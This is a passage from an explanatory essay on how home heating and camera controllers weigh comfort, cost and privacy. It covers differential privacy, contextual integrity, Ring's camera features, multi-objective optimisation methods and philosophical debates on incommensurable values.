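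Her own log is much harder to protect. Without noise, it has no privacy guarantee. If software flips each entry with a 10% chance, a "home" entry is nine times as likely when she is in as when she is out, which makes ε about 2.2 for each entry. The log has 288 entries a day, so the losses add up to an ε of more than 600, which guarantees practically nothing. She rarely leaves for just five minutes, so an observer can easily tell that a single "away" among twenty "home" entries is a flip.

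Differential privacy also doesn't prevent observers from learning about her from other people's data. If published totals show that most people on her street are out at 2 pm, a burglar can guess that she is out too, whether or not her thermostat contributed data. Jia and colleagues also object that the kinds of noise engineers usually add don't guarantee that a heating controller will still work well. Later work on hiding presence or appliance use has to solve the same problem.

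Contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's account of privacy, holds that a flow of information is wrong when it breaks the norms of the setting in which people share it. Judging a flow means asking who sends the information, whom it is about, who receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it passes. The woman does nothing wrong by giving her log to a repairer who is trying to find out why the furnace runs all night, but it would be badly wrong for the repairer to pass it to her former husband. The log is identical in both cases, and each of the other two measures gives the same number for both.

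A case in Sacramento shows why it matters who receives the data. According to EFF, a digital-rights organisation whose lawyers represented three petitioners, the city's electricity utility worked with police for more than a decade to search thousands of residents' smart-meter data for signs of cannabis growing, without suspecting anyone in particular. A county court ordered the programme to end because it violated a state privacy law. Nissenbaum's theory also explains the objection well, because customers supply those readings so that the utility can run the grid and bill them. High electricity use is also an unreliable sign of cannabis growing, since EFF pointed out that Christmas lights or a big fish tank can cause it too.

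Contextual integrity doesn't express privacy loss as a number, so a controller can't minimise that loss the way it minimises cost. It also depends on norms that people may not share. A husband and wife, for example, may disagree about whether it is normal for him to check when she came home. Nissenbaum allows for criticism of established norms that serve a setting badly, but a person has to make that judgment because software can't infer it from the log.

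It makes sense to decide who should receive a home controller's data before deciding how much detail they need. Starting with the privacy measures risks carefully blurring a log for someone who should not receive it at all. Neither measure captures how much the loss of privacy matters to the resident.

### Security cameras

Heating data can lose detail and still be useful, because controlling a furnace doesn't require identifying anyone. But people buy security cameras to see who was at the door. Differential privacy conflicts directly with that purpose, because enough noise to hide any one visitor would also hide a burglar.

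The dispute over Ring, Amazon's brand of doorbells and cameras, shows how one recording can protect some people and expose others. Hale (2026) reported in *Ring has been collecting visitor's facial biometrics without consent* that Ring's Familiar Faces feature can store the facial biometrics of anyone who enters the camera's view. A class action alleges that the company collected visitors' data without their consent. The feature is useful to the household because an alert about a stranger matters more than one about a daughter coming home from school. To tell them apart, however, the software has to examine the stranger's face too. The household agreed to this when it turned on the feature, but a courier delivering a parcel did not.

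By the standards of contextual integrity, the camera's defenders can fairly compare an owner seeing a visitor's face on camera to looking through a peephole before opening the door. That comparison doesn't justify a company keeping a searchable measurement of the face, because both the kind of information and the recipient are different.

Indoors, the norms are even less settled. A living room is a private place for the family, a place where guests are entertained and a workplace for a cleaner or nanny. Parents have a strong reason to check that their baby is safe, but the same footage can show the nanny eating lunch, which she has a strong reason not to want her employer to watch. Even the LG camera that stops monitoring when the first member of the household returns would keep filming a cleaner who works there alone, unless the household had registered her as a member. The law offers limited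 help because, as Seymour notes, European data protection rules consider only individual rights and fit poorly with data that several people create together in a shared home.

In August 2026, Ring began introducing default encryption with keys that change every five minutes. TechSpot's *Ring rolls out new privacy-focused encryption* (2026) reported that this could limit what the company can hand over to police. *Ring introduces better default encryption standards to address privacy concerns* (Bonk, 2026) reported that some data still goes to Ring's servers to run smart home controls, although the company deletes it after use. These changes restrict what Ring and the police can see, but the nanny's employer holds the account and can still watch her.

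In November, Ring announced an indoor drone that films as it flies preset paths through the home. Guariglia and Budington (2026) object to it outright in *Amazon Ring's New Indoor Surveillance Drone Is Not Compatible with Privacy*. After an alarm, the drone lets an owner who is away check several rooms without a permanent camera in each. But it removes a modest protection for everyone else in the house, who can learn where a fixed camera points and stay out of its view.

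## How a controller combines several goals into one choice

A controller that has numbers for comfort, cost and privacy still has to choose one setting for the air conditioner. Engineers can have it add the numbers together, keep within limits, rank the goals in strict order, or find the best available trade-offs and pick one. These methods can lead to different choices from the same numbers.

This example uses invented figures for one hot hour in the late afternoon, when electricity costs $0.40 per kWh and the residents want the home at 24 °C. Discomfort is measured in degree-hours above 24 °C.

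| Option | What the controller does | Electricity | Cost | Discomfort | Room-level presence records |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Holds 24 °C | 3.0 kWh | $1.20 | 0 | None |
| B | Lets the home reach 26 °C | 1.5 kWh | $0.60 | 2 | None |
| C | Cools only the occupied rooms | 1.8 kWh | $0.72 | 0.5 | One hour |
| D | Holds 25 °C | 2.5 kWh | $1.00 | 1 | None |

Option C does well on cost and comfort because the controller has data on which rooms people are in, but it leaves an hour of records showing where they were. Option D saves little compared with A, which can happen when equipment runs inefficiently at part load.

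### Adding the numbers together

In a weighted sum, the controller multiplies each objective by a weight, adds the results and chooses the option with the lowest total. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a set of test problems for software with several goals, attributes the method's popularity to its simplicity. For the hot hour, the sum is:

Total = cost + (w × degree-hours) + (p × hours of presence records)

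Here w is the price in dollars of one degree-hour, and p is the price of one hour of presence records. The calculation requires these prices, whether or not they make moral sense.

| Option | Total if w = $0.40 | Total if w = $0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| B | $1.40 | $1.00 |
| C | $0.92 + p | $0.82 + p |
| D | $1.40 | $1.20 |

At $0.40 per degree-hour, the controller chooses C if an hour of presence records costs up to $0.28, and A above that. At $0.20 per degree-hour, it chooses C up to $0.18, and B above that.

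Suppose two households both price an hour of records at 25 cents. The one that minds heat more gets C, and the other gets B. Only one household has a controller that tracks people from room to room, even though both have the same view of privacy. A resident who moves a comfort slider may therefore change how much the system records without touching any privacy setting.

The result also depends on units. Suppose a software update starts counting discomfort in degree-minutes and nobody changes the weight of 0.40. B now has 120 units of discomfort, C has 30 and D has 60, so their totals rise to $48.60, $12.72 and $25.00. A's total is still $1.20, so the controller picks A even if it adds no penalty for presence records. It would also pick A with a weight of 0.20, so both households would get the same expensive cooling. To restore the original choice, an engineer would have to divide the weight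 by 60, to about two-thirds of a cent per degree-minute.

That mistake is easy to spot because everyone knows how many minutes are in an hour, but there is no such conversion between dollars and discomfort. In *Multiobjective Model Predictive Control for Residential Demand Response Management Under Uncertainty*, Lin, Chiu and colleagues (2026) object that designers usually set the weights in advance without a systematic method, even though the outcome is highly sensitive to them.

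### A weighted sum for 6,000 buildings

Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues (2026), in *Building2Building*, faced this problem on a large scale. Their benchmark has 6,000 simulated buildings, including 1,000 houses modelled on the housing stock of Québec. Researchers use it to test controllers based on reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. At each time step, the reward is:

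r = −[1 / (Z × τT)] × Σ(Tz − Tz,target)² − (wE / τE) × E

Both parts are penalties, so the best possible reward is zero. The first part measures discomfort. The software squares the difference between the actual temperature, Tz, and the target in each of the building's Z zones, then averages the squares. The second part measures energy. E is the heating and cooling energy used per square metre in that step, and wE is the weight on saving it.

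The constants τT and τE put the two parts on similar scales. Taboga and colleagues set τT to 1 because a degree means the same thing in every building. Energy use depends on the equipment, building type and climate, so they set τE to the average energy a conventional controller uses per step in that type of building and climate. E/τE is therefore 1 when energy use matches that average.

If a controller applies weights to the raw quantities for each goal, the same weight could be a heavy penalty in one building and a trivial one in another. Taboga and colleagues say weights are difficult to choose because performance is highly sensitive to them. They consider it extremely challenging, if not impossible, to express the same trade-off across thousands of buildings with a single set of weights on raw quantities.

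After normalisation, wE sets how heavily energy use counts against temperature error. At a wE of 0.5, using the usual amount of energy lowers the reward as much as having every zone about 0.7 °C off target. At a wE of 5, the equivalent error is about 2.2 °C, so a controller can increase its reward by switching everything off, as long as the temperature then drifts less than that from the target.

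Taboga and colleagues trained controllers with weights of 0, 0.5, 1 and 5. Energy use fell as the weight rose. Temperatures barely changed in a medium office, but in a small office, high weights produced a controller that turned off the heating and cooling. The researchers kept 0.5 for the benchmark because it caused no such failure in a small test set of buildings, in winter or summer. That is a reasonable way to choose a test setting, but it doesn't show that occupants would choose 0.5.

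The average over zones also doesn't show who is uncomfortable. In a five-zone building, one room 2 °C off target adds 0.8 to the penalty, about the same as five rooms each 0.9 °C off. Parents are unlikely to consider the two cases equally bad if the one room is their baby's bedroom.

Even a well-chosen reward doesn't guarantee good control. With a constant target of 21 °C and a wE of 0.5, the learned controllers beat the conventional one in all eight test houses in one season and in none in the other. Their median penalty was about a quarter of the conventional controller's in the good season and 3.6 times as large in the bad one.

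### The option that no weight selects

In the hot-hour example, D is cheaper than A and cooler than B. Many people would see it as the natural compromise, but a controller that uses a weighted sum never selects it.

D costs 20 cents less than A but adds one degree-hour, so it beats A only if a degree-hour is worth less than 20 cents. D costs 40 cents more than B but has one fewer degree-hour, so it beats B only if a degree-hour is worth more than 40 cents. No weight meets both conditions, so the controller never chooses D. The weight on presence records doesn't change this, because none of these three options creates any.

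On a graph of cost against discomfort, D lies on the expensive side of the straight line between A and B, so whatever the weights, either A or B has a lower weighted sum than D. *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024), a textbook, shows that when the best trade-offs curve this way, weighted sums find only the extreme solutions. It therefore describes the method as problematic if nobody knows the shape of the curve in advance.

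To a household that has ruled out C, the slider would seem broken. The controller chooses B below 30 cents per degree-hour and A above it, so moving the slider does nothing for most of its length and then suddenly makes the home two degrees cooler.

There is a good argument for the weighted sum if a resident cares only about totals. Over two such afternoons, choosing A once and B once costs $1.80 and causes two degree-hours of discomfort. Choosing D twice causes the same discomfort but costs $2.00, so that resident should never want D. A resident who wants every afternoon to be bearable has a reason to prefer it. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) makes a similar distinction for a daily commuter, who may want a good balance on average or on every trip, and notes that these call for different methods.

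How the engineer measures discomfort also affects the choice. If the engineer squares the degrees above 24 °C, an hour at 26 °C counts as four units and an hour at 25 °C as one. At 15 cents a unit, D's total is $1.15, while A and B both come to $1.20. If the household has ruled out C, D now has the lowest total for any weight between about 13 and 20 cents.

The controller can also reach D by combining the numbers differently. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) describes the Chebyshev method, which starts from an ideal point with the best value of every objective. The controller finds each option's largest weighted shortfall from that point and picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. Leaving C aside, the ideal point here is a cost of $0.60 and no discomfort. With discomfort weighted at $0.40 per degree-hour, A falls short by 60 cents on cost,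 B by 80 cents on discomfort, and D by 40 cents on each, so the controller picks D.

The Chebyshev method needs an ideal point, which a learning controller doesn't know at the start. *GraphAllocBench* estimated one during training and updated it as training continued. A smoothed version of the method was the most robust of those tested on problems where the trade-offs curved strongly in the direction that weighted sums handle badly.

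### Setting limits

A constraint removes options instead of penalizing them. If the household forbids room-level presence records, the controller cannot choose C. It then chooses A if a degree-hour is priced at $0.40 and B if it is priced at $0.20.

These are the same choices that the weighted sum makes when it penalizes presence records heavily, so the ban has an implied price. Switching from C to A adds 48 cents to the bill and removes half a degree-hour of discomfort, worth 20 cents at $0.40 per degree-hour. The ban costs the household the equivalent of 28 cents an hour, or about $34 over a summer with 120 such hours. Some households would gladly pay that, but they need to know the figure to decide sensibly.

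Putting a high price on presence records is less safe than banning them. At 30 cents an hour, they are just expensive enough for the controller to choose A over C. If the price of electricity doubles to $0.80 per kWh, the totals become $2.40 for A, $2.00 for B, $1.94 for C and $2.40 for D. The controller then switches to C and starts recording presence, although nobody in the home has changed their mind about privacy.

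Limits can also lead the controller to D. If the household asks for the cheapest option with no presence records and at most one degree-hour of discomfort, the controller chooses D, because A costs more and B is too warm. But a small change to a limit can have a large effect. With a limit of 0.9 degree-hours, the controller has to choose A, which costs another 20 cents. With a limit of two degree-hours, it chooses B, and the rule doesn't reward further cooling.

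In *User-Centric Multiobjective Approach to Privacy Preservation and Energy Cost Minimization*, Chang, Chiu and colleagues (2018) treated comfort as a fixed requirement. Their scheduler had to give flexible appliances a minimum amount of power and start the others by a certain time. Within those limits, it optimized for privacy and low cost. They acknowledged that this was simplistic, since thermal comfort depends on things like the weather and how many people are home.

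Several limits together may rule out every option. If the household already requires at most one degree-hour and no records, adding a budget of $0.90 leaves none of the four options. Designers need to decide in advance what the controller does in that case. In Lin and colleagues' home energy system, it can always fall back on leaving the battery idle and running the appliances as usual.

*EnergyBridge* (2026), a benchmark for household energy management, combines limits with weights. Its controller lists possible plans for heating and cooling, hot water, household tasks and car charging, and considers only those that respect the setpoint limits, the time windows for tasks and the charging times. It then predicts six steps ahead for each plan and adds up four weighted terms: energy cost, user discomfort, a grid term and a term for slack. In optimisation, slack usually means the amount by which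 a plan breaks a limit when the designer allows but penalises this.

The discomfort term in *EnergyBridge* averages whichever components are active, which can include room temperature, the timing of tasks and car charging. Temperature makes up half of the average when two components are active, but only a quarter when four are. Plugging in a car can therefore reduce the effect of room temperature on the controller's choice, even though every weight stays the same.

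Limits make most sense for things the household would not trade away for any realistic gain, such as the minimum temperature that protects a frail resident. They are crude for ordinary comfort, because every setting within the limit counts as equally good.

### Ranking the goals in strict order

With a strict order, the controller first finds the options that are best for the most important goal. It uses the second goal only to choose among those, and the third only if options are still tied. Researchers call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

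If the household ranks privacy first, comfort second and cost third, the controller chooses A, because A, B and D tie on privacy and A is the most comfortable of the three. If cost comes second and comfort third, it chooses B, the cheapest of the three. The third goal affects neither choice, so with comfort ahead of cost, the controller would choose A even if it cost $12.

A tolerance makes the order less extreme. Suppose the controller keeps every option within one degree-hour of the most comfortable. A and D both remain, and D wins because it is cheaper. With a tolerance of two degree-hours, B also remains and wins. The size of the tolerance therefore affects the balance between comfort and cost much as a weight would, and someone has to choose it.

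In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) developed learning algorithms that rank goals in a strict order, with a small tolerance. They stress that, unlike with a constraint, the designer doesn't need to know in advance what level of safety is achievable. If the air conditioner can't get the home below 27 °C during a heatwave, for example, a limit of one degree-hour is impossible to meet. A controller that ranks comfort first would make the home as cool as possible and then look for the cheapest way to do so.

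The algorithms of Skalse and colleagues guarantee safe behaviour only in the finished controller, not while it is learning. A maker who used them would need to train the controller in simulation, because one that learned by trial and error in someone's home could violate the household's top priority many times before it learned not to.

Fixed weights can't reliably imitate a strict order of priority. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (de las Heras Molins, Yalcinkaya and colleagues, 2026) lists this as a known limitation of weighted sums. For example, the 30-cent price on presence records protected privacy only until electricity became more expensive.

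### Choosing from a Pareto front

The Pareto front is the set of options for which no objective can improve without another getting worse. All four options in the example are on it. C is cheaper and cooler than D, but D creates no presence records. If D created an hour of them, C would be at least as good in every respect and D would no longer be on the front.

An engineer can calculate the front without deciding how much comfort is worth. Lin and colleagues did this for a simulated home with a battery and six appliances. Their software searched for schedules that met the physical limits and discarded any that were worse than another on both cost and dissatisfaction. The remaining schedules formed the front, and the software chose one of them. It could update its forecasts and plan again every hour. Costs rose by 0.52% when prices, demand and solar output were uncertain, compared with at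 least 2.3% for the other methods tested.

The system still used weights, because Lin and colleagues' measure of dissatisfaction is a weighted sum. With their settings, delaying one appliance by nine hours adds 0.73 to dissatisfaction, while switching off another, which normally draws 1.4 kW, adds 0.78 per hour. A household that would much rather wait for clean laundry than go without air conditioning would disagree with that comparison, and a graph of cost against dissatisfaction wouldn't show that disagreement.

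Someone also has to pick a point on the front. Chang and colleagues drew up a front for energy cost and privacy. They measured privacy by how much a home's power use varied over the day, since perfectly steady use reveals no activity. They argued against adding the two together because a sum of quantities in different units may be meaningless, even after normalisation. Instead, their software chose the solution closest to an ideal one.

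Measuring closeness to the ideal also requires a common scale. In the hot-hour example, an engineer could rescale each objective so that the best of the four options scores 0 and the worst scores 1. The distances from the ideal are then 1.00 for A, 1.00 for B, 1.05 for C and 0.83 for D, so the controller would choose D. But this rescaling implicitly treats an hour of presence records as equivalent to 60 cents or two degree-hours, because those are the gaps between the best and worst options.

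Adding an option that nobody wants can change the controller's choice. Suppose the controller also considers switching off the air conditioner, which costs nothing and causes six degree-hours of discomfort. The scales for cost and discomfort stretch to include this option, so B's distance falls to 0.60 and D's rises to 0.85. The controller now picks B, although B and D have not changed and the new option does badly, with a distance of 1.00.

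Other systems use different rules for this last step. Bhatt and colleagues compared controllers for their simulated office with TOPSIS, a standard ranking method that also scores options higher the closer they are to an ideal solution. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues describe a controller that finds a Pareto front of settings for several zones and uses social welfare criteria to choose one. The search can be slow because temperature and carbon dioxide levels change over minutes.

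The simplest alternative is to show a resident the front. "One degree warmer saves 20 cents, and two degrees warmer saves 60" is easier to judge than a weight of 0.30. But few people would want to make this choice every hour, so a practical system would have to remember it and apply it to later hours with different prices and weather.

### Training one controller for many weightings

Reinforcement learning usually requires a single reward, so the engineer has to set a weight for each goal before training. Hayes and colleagues describe a usual routine in which the engineer chooses the weights, trains the software, looks at how it behaves, and adjusts the weights if the result is unsatisfactory. They object that the engineer sees the results of only those weightings that happen to be tried. The engineer also has to guess the preferences of the people affected, and train the software again if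 those preferences change.

A single score explains very little about a controller's choice. Suppose a resident whose comfort weight is $0.20 per degree-hour asks why the home reached 26 °C instead of staying at 24 °C. A system that stores only totals could report that the warmer option scored 20 cents better. A system that keeps the objectives separate could report that it saved 60 cents and added two degree-hours of discomfort. The resident could then dispute either the estimate or the weight.

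Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards separate during training. In a common version, which de las Heras Molins and colleagues describe, the controller is a neural network that receives the weights as an input, alongside its observations. At the start of each training run, the software draws random weights that add up to 1. The first simulated day might have 0.8 for comfort and 0.2 for cost, and the next might have 0.3 and 0.7. After each run, the software adjusts the network to increase the following sum for the weights it was given:

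Value = (w₁ × comfort reward) + (w₂ × cost reward)

Over many runs, the network learns how to behave under a range of weights. Once it is installed, a resident can enter new weights and the behaviour can change immediately, without further training. *Pareto Set Learning for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a variant in which a second network takes the weights and generates a separate controller for each setting, so that one network doesn't have to serve conflicting preferences.

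A controller can accept new weights without following them. De las Heras Molins and colleagues used three video games to test whether raising the weight on a goal led to more of it. In Tetris it did for all three goals, with correlations between 0.70 and 0.87. In Snake, raising the weight on one goal led to less of it, with a correlation of −0.66. In the third game, one weight had almost no effect.

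The usual performance scores may not show whether a program follows the weights it is given. In two of the three games, a program that ignored the weights did better than the adjustable one on the most commonly reported score. A home controller could likewise have excellent average results even if its comfort slider does nothing or works backwards. To find out, a maker would have to move the slider and measure what happens to temperature and cost.

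Results from simulated buildings also suggest that the same slider position could give a good compromise in one home and an uncomfortable one in another. In *BEAVER*, Liu, Umenberger and Chen (2025) trained adjustable controllers to balance comfort and energy cost. The trade-offs were reasonable overall, but comfort was rather poor. When they changed the wall insulation, performance held up in four of five versions and dropped clearly in the fifth, and training on a mixture of buildings barely helped. A controller trained in a warm marine climate performed about as well in a hot, humid one, but worse in the four other climates they tried.

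## Whether comfort, energy saving and privacy can share one scale

A controller can treat a degree-hour as worth 30 cents and an hour of presence records as worth 28 cents once someone enters those figures. The calculation works even if the figures are badly chosen. Philosophers disagree about whether values as different as comfort and privacy have a correct exchange rate.

### Welfare, duty and right

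Comfort is a form of welfare. It is good for the person who feels it, and she can give some up to save money without wronging anyone.

Part of the value of saving energy is also welfare, because it lowers the bill. But some residents regard cutting emissions as something they owe others. If they are right, the comfort of a warm house doesn't make up for failing to meet that obligation. Cila and colleagues cite research by Sovacool and colleagues, who found that people with smart heating care about their own pleasure, about money and control, and about helping others, all at the same time. They also mention parents who teach their children not to waste electricity by having them turn off the lights. An automatic switch would save the same electricity, but it wouldn't teach the children to avoid waste.

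Privacy is often a claim against other people. If a nanny has a right not to be filmed while she eats lunch, her employers can't override it by showing that four family members would each gain a little from the footage. A weighted sum adds up those gains, but even a large total is no substitute for the nanny's permission.

### No common unit, or no ranking

Two values are incommensurable if no common unit measures both, and two options are incomparable if nobody can rank them, even as equals. Incommensurable things can still be ranked. The Greeks called the side and diagonal of a square incommensurable because no unit of length fits a whole number of times into both, but the diagonal is longer. Similarly, a parent may be certain that a warm nursery matters more than charging the car cheaply overnight, without knowing how many times more.

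The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* notes that usage of "incommensurable" varies. The philosophers Joseph Raz and Ruth Chang differ on whether it means the same as "incomparable". Raz used the words interchangeably, while Chang 
distinguishes values that lack a common unit of measurement (incommensurable) from options that can't be ranked (incomparable). The distinction matters for software because a weighted sum needs an exchange rate between values, while a strict order of priorities needs only rankings. A controller can still rank options if comfort and privacy are merely incommensurable, but it has no ranking to follow if two options are incomparable.

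Options can differ in kind and still be comparable. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, points out that a very poor example of one kind of thing can almost always be compared with a superb example of another. Almost anyone would rather let a thermostat maker see one hallway temperature reading than spend a January night without heating. Chang also insists that every comparison is made in some respect. For a household, that respect might be "best overall for this home", which may just be a list of everything that matters there.

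### The small-improvement argument

The hard cases are less lopsided. Suppose a woman who lives alone is choosing how to cool her home. With the room plan, sensors detect which room she is in and the system cools only that room. This saves her $60 over the summer, but the maker keeps the records of her movements. With the whole-house plan, nobody records her movements. She understands both plans and has thought hard about them, but she can't call either one better.

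The small-improvement argument, which Chang traces to Ronald de Sousa and which Raz also used, shows that the plans aren't equally good either:

1. Neither plan is better than the other.
2. A room plan that saves $61 is better than one that saves $60.
3. The room plan that saves $61 is still not better than the whole-house plan.
4. Therefore the original plans are not equally good, because anything better than one of two equals is also better than the other.

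If two otherwise identical electricity tariffs both cost $90, taking a dollar off one makes it the better choice. A similarly small improvement to one of the woman's options doesn't settle her decision.

A sceptic can reply that the woman may have misjudged one of the premises, so Chang gives a version that doesn't depend on anyone's judgment of a particular pair. The woman would choose the room plan if it saved $1,000 and refuse it if it saved nothing. Chang assumes that, between options this different, a single dollar can't turn the worse one into the better one. So at some saving between $0 and $1,000, say $60, neither plan is better. The plans can't be equally good at that point, because the room plan would then be worse at $59.50 and better at $60.50, which Chang's assumption rules out.

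### Ignorance, vagueness or parity

One explanation is that either one plan is better or the two are equal, and the woman doesn't know which. This is plausible for many household decisions, because few residents know how much a sensor will save them or who will read its log.

Chang answers with a case in which ignorance seems unlikely. Someone tastes a sharp coffee and a fragrant tea and finds neither better. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first, but still not better than the coffee. The drinker knows everything relevant, and nobody else is a higher authority on how the drinks taste to her. Chang concedes that a sceptic could accept this and still blame ignorance for harder questions, such as which of two careers is better. The woman's choice is more like the choice between careers, since it depends on what happens to her data. A designer can test for ignorance by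 showing her a month of real savings and the actual log. If she still hesitates, missing facts are a less likely explanation.

The economist and philosopher John Broome offers another explanation in *Is incommensurability vagueness?* (1997). He holds one option fixed and ranks versions of the other from best to worst, such as room plans that save anywhere from $1,000 to nothing. For some versions in the middle, neither option is clearly better. Raz would say it is false that either is better in these cases, while Broome thinks it is neither true nor false, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald.

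Broome's argument depends on what he calls the collapsing principle. If it is false that the whole-house plan is better than the room plan, but not false that the room plan is better than the whole-house plan, then the room plan is better. Broome defends this by imagining that officials must name a Canberra suburb after the greatest Australian who doesn't yet have a suburb. Suppose there are two candidates, Exe and Wye. Calling Wye the greater of the two would be false, but calling Exe the greater would not. The suburb should then obviously be named after Exe.

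Suppose that "better" is false throughout the zone but the zone has a blurred upper edge, around $90. At $90 it would be definitely false that the whole-house plan is better, but unclear whether the room plan is. By the collapsing principle, the room plan would then be better, so the edge can't be blurred. "The room plan is better" would have to switch from true to false at an exact saving, to the cent, that nobody could ever find. Broome finds that incredible, so he concludes that the whole zone is vague. He admits that his own view also implies a sharp boundary, between true and not true, but he finds that less objectionable.

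Several philosophers have published counterexamples to the collapsing principle, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, these weaken Broome's argument. But the vagueness view doesn't depend on that argument. Luke Elson, in *Incommensurability as Vagueness*, argues that vagueness can explain most of the puzzling features of these cases without the principle.

Chang's own explanation is parity, a fourth way for options to compare besides better, worse and equal. To show that options in the zone are still comparable, she imagines repeatedly making one of them slightly worse in one respect. Her example starts with Michelangelo and ends with Talentlessi, a hopeless sculptor who is clearly less creative than Mozart. A single small step seems unlikely to turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one. If no step does, Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too, although neither is more creative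 and they aren't equally creative. Similarly, if the room plan's savings shrink a dollar at a time to nothing, it becomes clearly worse than the whole-house plan, so by Chang's reasoning the original plans are comparable.

Chang restricts the argument in two ways that matter in a home. First, the steps must not introduce a new kind of value. Gradually shrinking the energy savings meets this condition, but gradually making the records more detailed does not, because at some point a log of occupied rooms becomes evidence of an illness or an affair. Second, people must be able to balance the considerations against each other. If nobody can weigh one resident's wellbeing against another's, a small change can make two arrangements comparable, for example by leaving one resident better off and nobody worse off.

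Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that the step-by-step argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable", like the old puzzle in which removing one grain never turns a heap into a non-heap. Chang had anticipated this objection and suggested that things can't be more or less comparable, though she wasn't sure this was decisive. Elson argues that her defence fails.

Engineers can build a thermostat without settling this dispute, but each view implies a different design. If the problem is ignorance, the system should give the resident better information. If the problem is vagueness, the system can calculate with a range of reasonable weights instead of one. Broome describes an idea of this kind from the economist Amartya Sen, who counts one option as clearly above another only if it ranks higher under every combination of weights in the range. In the earlier four-option example, holding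 25 °C ranks below both holding 24 °C and letting the home reach 26 °C at every weight from 25 to 35 cents per degree-hour, so the controller could drop it and ask the household about the other three.

If the plans are on a par, the woman can reasonably choose either, but the system should remember her choice. Otherwise she could switch from the whole-house plan to a room plan that saves only $59, and later back to a whole-house plan with a new $2 fee. Each switch looks defensible, but she ends up with the same plan she started with and $2 less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Broome thinks she should stick with her decision unless she now rejects it. Chang thinks committing to an option can itself give her a reason to keep it.

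None of these views supports a controller that starts tracking someone because the price of electricity rose by a cent, since the controller's calculation, though exact, relies on an inexact weight.

### Whether every choice sets a price

An economist might object that a common scale must exist, because the woman has to choose something and her choices show what she values. If she turns down the room plan and its $60 but would accept it for $100, her privacy is worth between $60 and $100 to her. With enough such choices, the economist could work out a price for everything in the house.

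The prices are real in the sense that the earlier household was giving up about $34 a summer by banning presence records, and it is better off knowing that. Implied prices can also expose mistakes. A family that gives up a $60 saving to keep one bedroom unmonitored, but puts a microphone in the next bedroom for a $5 discount, should probably check what the microphone records.

But an implied price describes a choice without showing what the values are worth. If the woman picks the whole-house plan by tossing a coin, the economist can calculate the same minimum of $60, although privacy played no part in the choice. Her choices may also imply different prices on different days without any mistake, because a record of the kitchen on Tuesday and a record of the bedroom on Saturday are different goods. The economist can price each one separately, but then the common scale only lists her choices.

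Raz raises a different objection. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes his example of someone who is indignant at being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz doesn't think the indignation means that companionship is worth more than the money. If it did, anyone who took the money would be acting against reason, and he thinks they might just have chosen another kind of life. In his view, being a companion requires refusing to put the two on one scale. Chang's *Against Constitutive Incommensurability* describes his parallel claim that people who would sell a friend's company aren't capable of friendship. A couple might react the same way if a business offered them $50 a month for recordings of their dinner conversations.

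Chang objects that Raz's argument makes incommensurability depend on social conventions. That may be less of a problem for a home than for a general theory of value, since privacy at home depends partly on convention. But the argument covers only cases where pricing something damages it, so it doesn't apply to warmth, which people can price without harming their relationships.

Elizabeth Anderson argues that comparing the overall worth of two goods sometimes has no practical point, and that such a comparison is then neither true nor false. If someone could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship, she thinks they should ask what they owe to each person, not which relationship is worth more. Chang replies that people do sometimes have to compare such goods. For example, a thermostat will either cool the house at 6 pm or not. Anderson's question about what people owe each other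 still fits the nanny's case better than a price does.

### Asking people for a price

*“What if?” Predicting Individual Users’ Smart Home Privacy Preferences and Their Changes* reports an online survey that asked 698 people in the United States to put a dollar value on privacy in a $49 voice assistant. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of four versions of the question. Two groups imagined a device with little or no privacy protection and gave the most they would pay to add protection, either when buying the device or later. The other two imagined a device with protection and gave the discount or refund they would accept for letting the maker collect and share their information.

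| Question | Average | Answered $0 | Average without the $0 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay extra when buying | $14.40 | 17% | $19.30 |
| Pay a fee later | $13.30 | 24.5% | $19.40 |
| Take a discount when buying | $12.00 | 53.5% | $31.90 |
| Take a refund later | $11.80 | 46.2% | $37.80 |

From people's explanations, the researchers found that 62% of those who answered $0 to the discount and refund questions were unwilling to put a price on their privacy. The average discount of $12 therefore counts many refusals as offers to give up privacy for nothing. In the groups that could pay for protection, 58% of those who answered $0 said the protection should already have been included.

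With zero values excluded, people wanted much more to give up privacy they had than they would pay to gain it. The researchers attribute this to loss aversion, the tendency to mind losing something more than missing out on it. If a controller used a single weight for privacy, someone would have to choose between these figures, and the choice would depend on whether the household starts with privacy or without it.

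The researchers also trained software to predict each person's figure from their general concerns about online privacy, the version of the question and, in one variant, their comfort with manufacturers. Its typical error, measured so that large misses count more, was $12.46 on the tenth of respondents set aside for testing, but averaged $15.10 when they repeated the test on different parts of the sample. The software was barely better than always guessing the group's average. The standard deviations of the answers in the four groups ranged from $12 to $18.90, so guessing the average would give an error of about $16 if the groups were equal in size. The software also predicted that an average user would pay $31.24 for protection when buying the device, more than twice what people in that group had offered on average.

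The survey shows that many people will put a price on a package of privacy protections for a cheap gadget. It can't be used to price an hour of presence records, and no money changed hands. The refusals are consistent with Raz's view, but they don't prove it. Some people may have been protesting the question, and others may have had a price well above $49. Nearly 10% of those offered a discount asked for the full $49.

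### Privacy as a fixed limit

If people won't sell their privacy, a controller could treat it as a limit that no saving can justify crossing. That limit fits the nanny's claim and still works when electricity prices change. Taken literally, though, it would give absurd results. In James Griffin's terms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia explains them, one value trumps another if even the smallest amount of it outweighs any amount of the other. If privacy trumped comfort in this sense, a controller would let a frail man's bedroom fall to 10 °C rather than tell a repairer that the furnace had failed.

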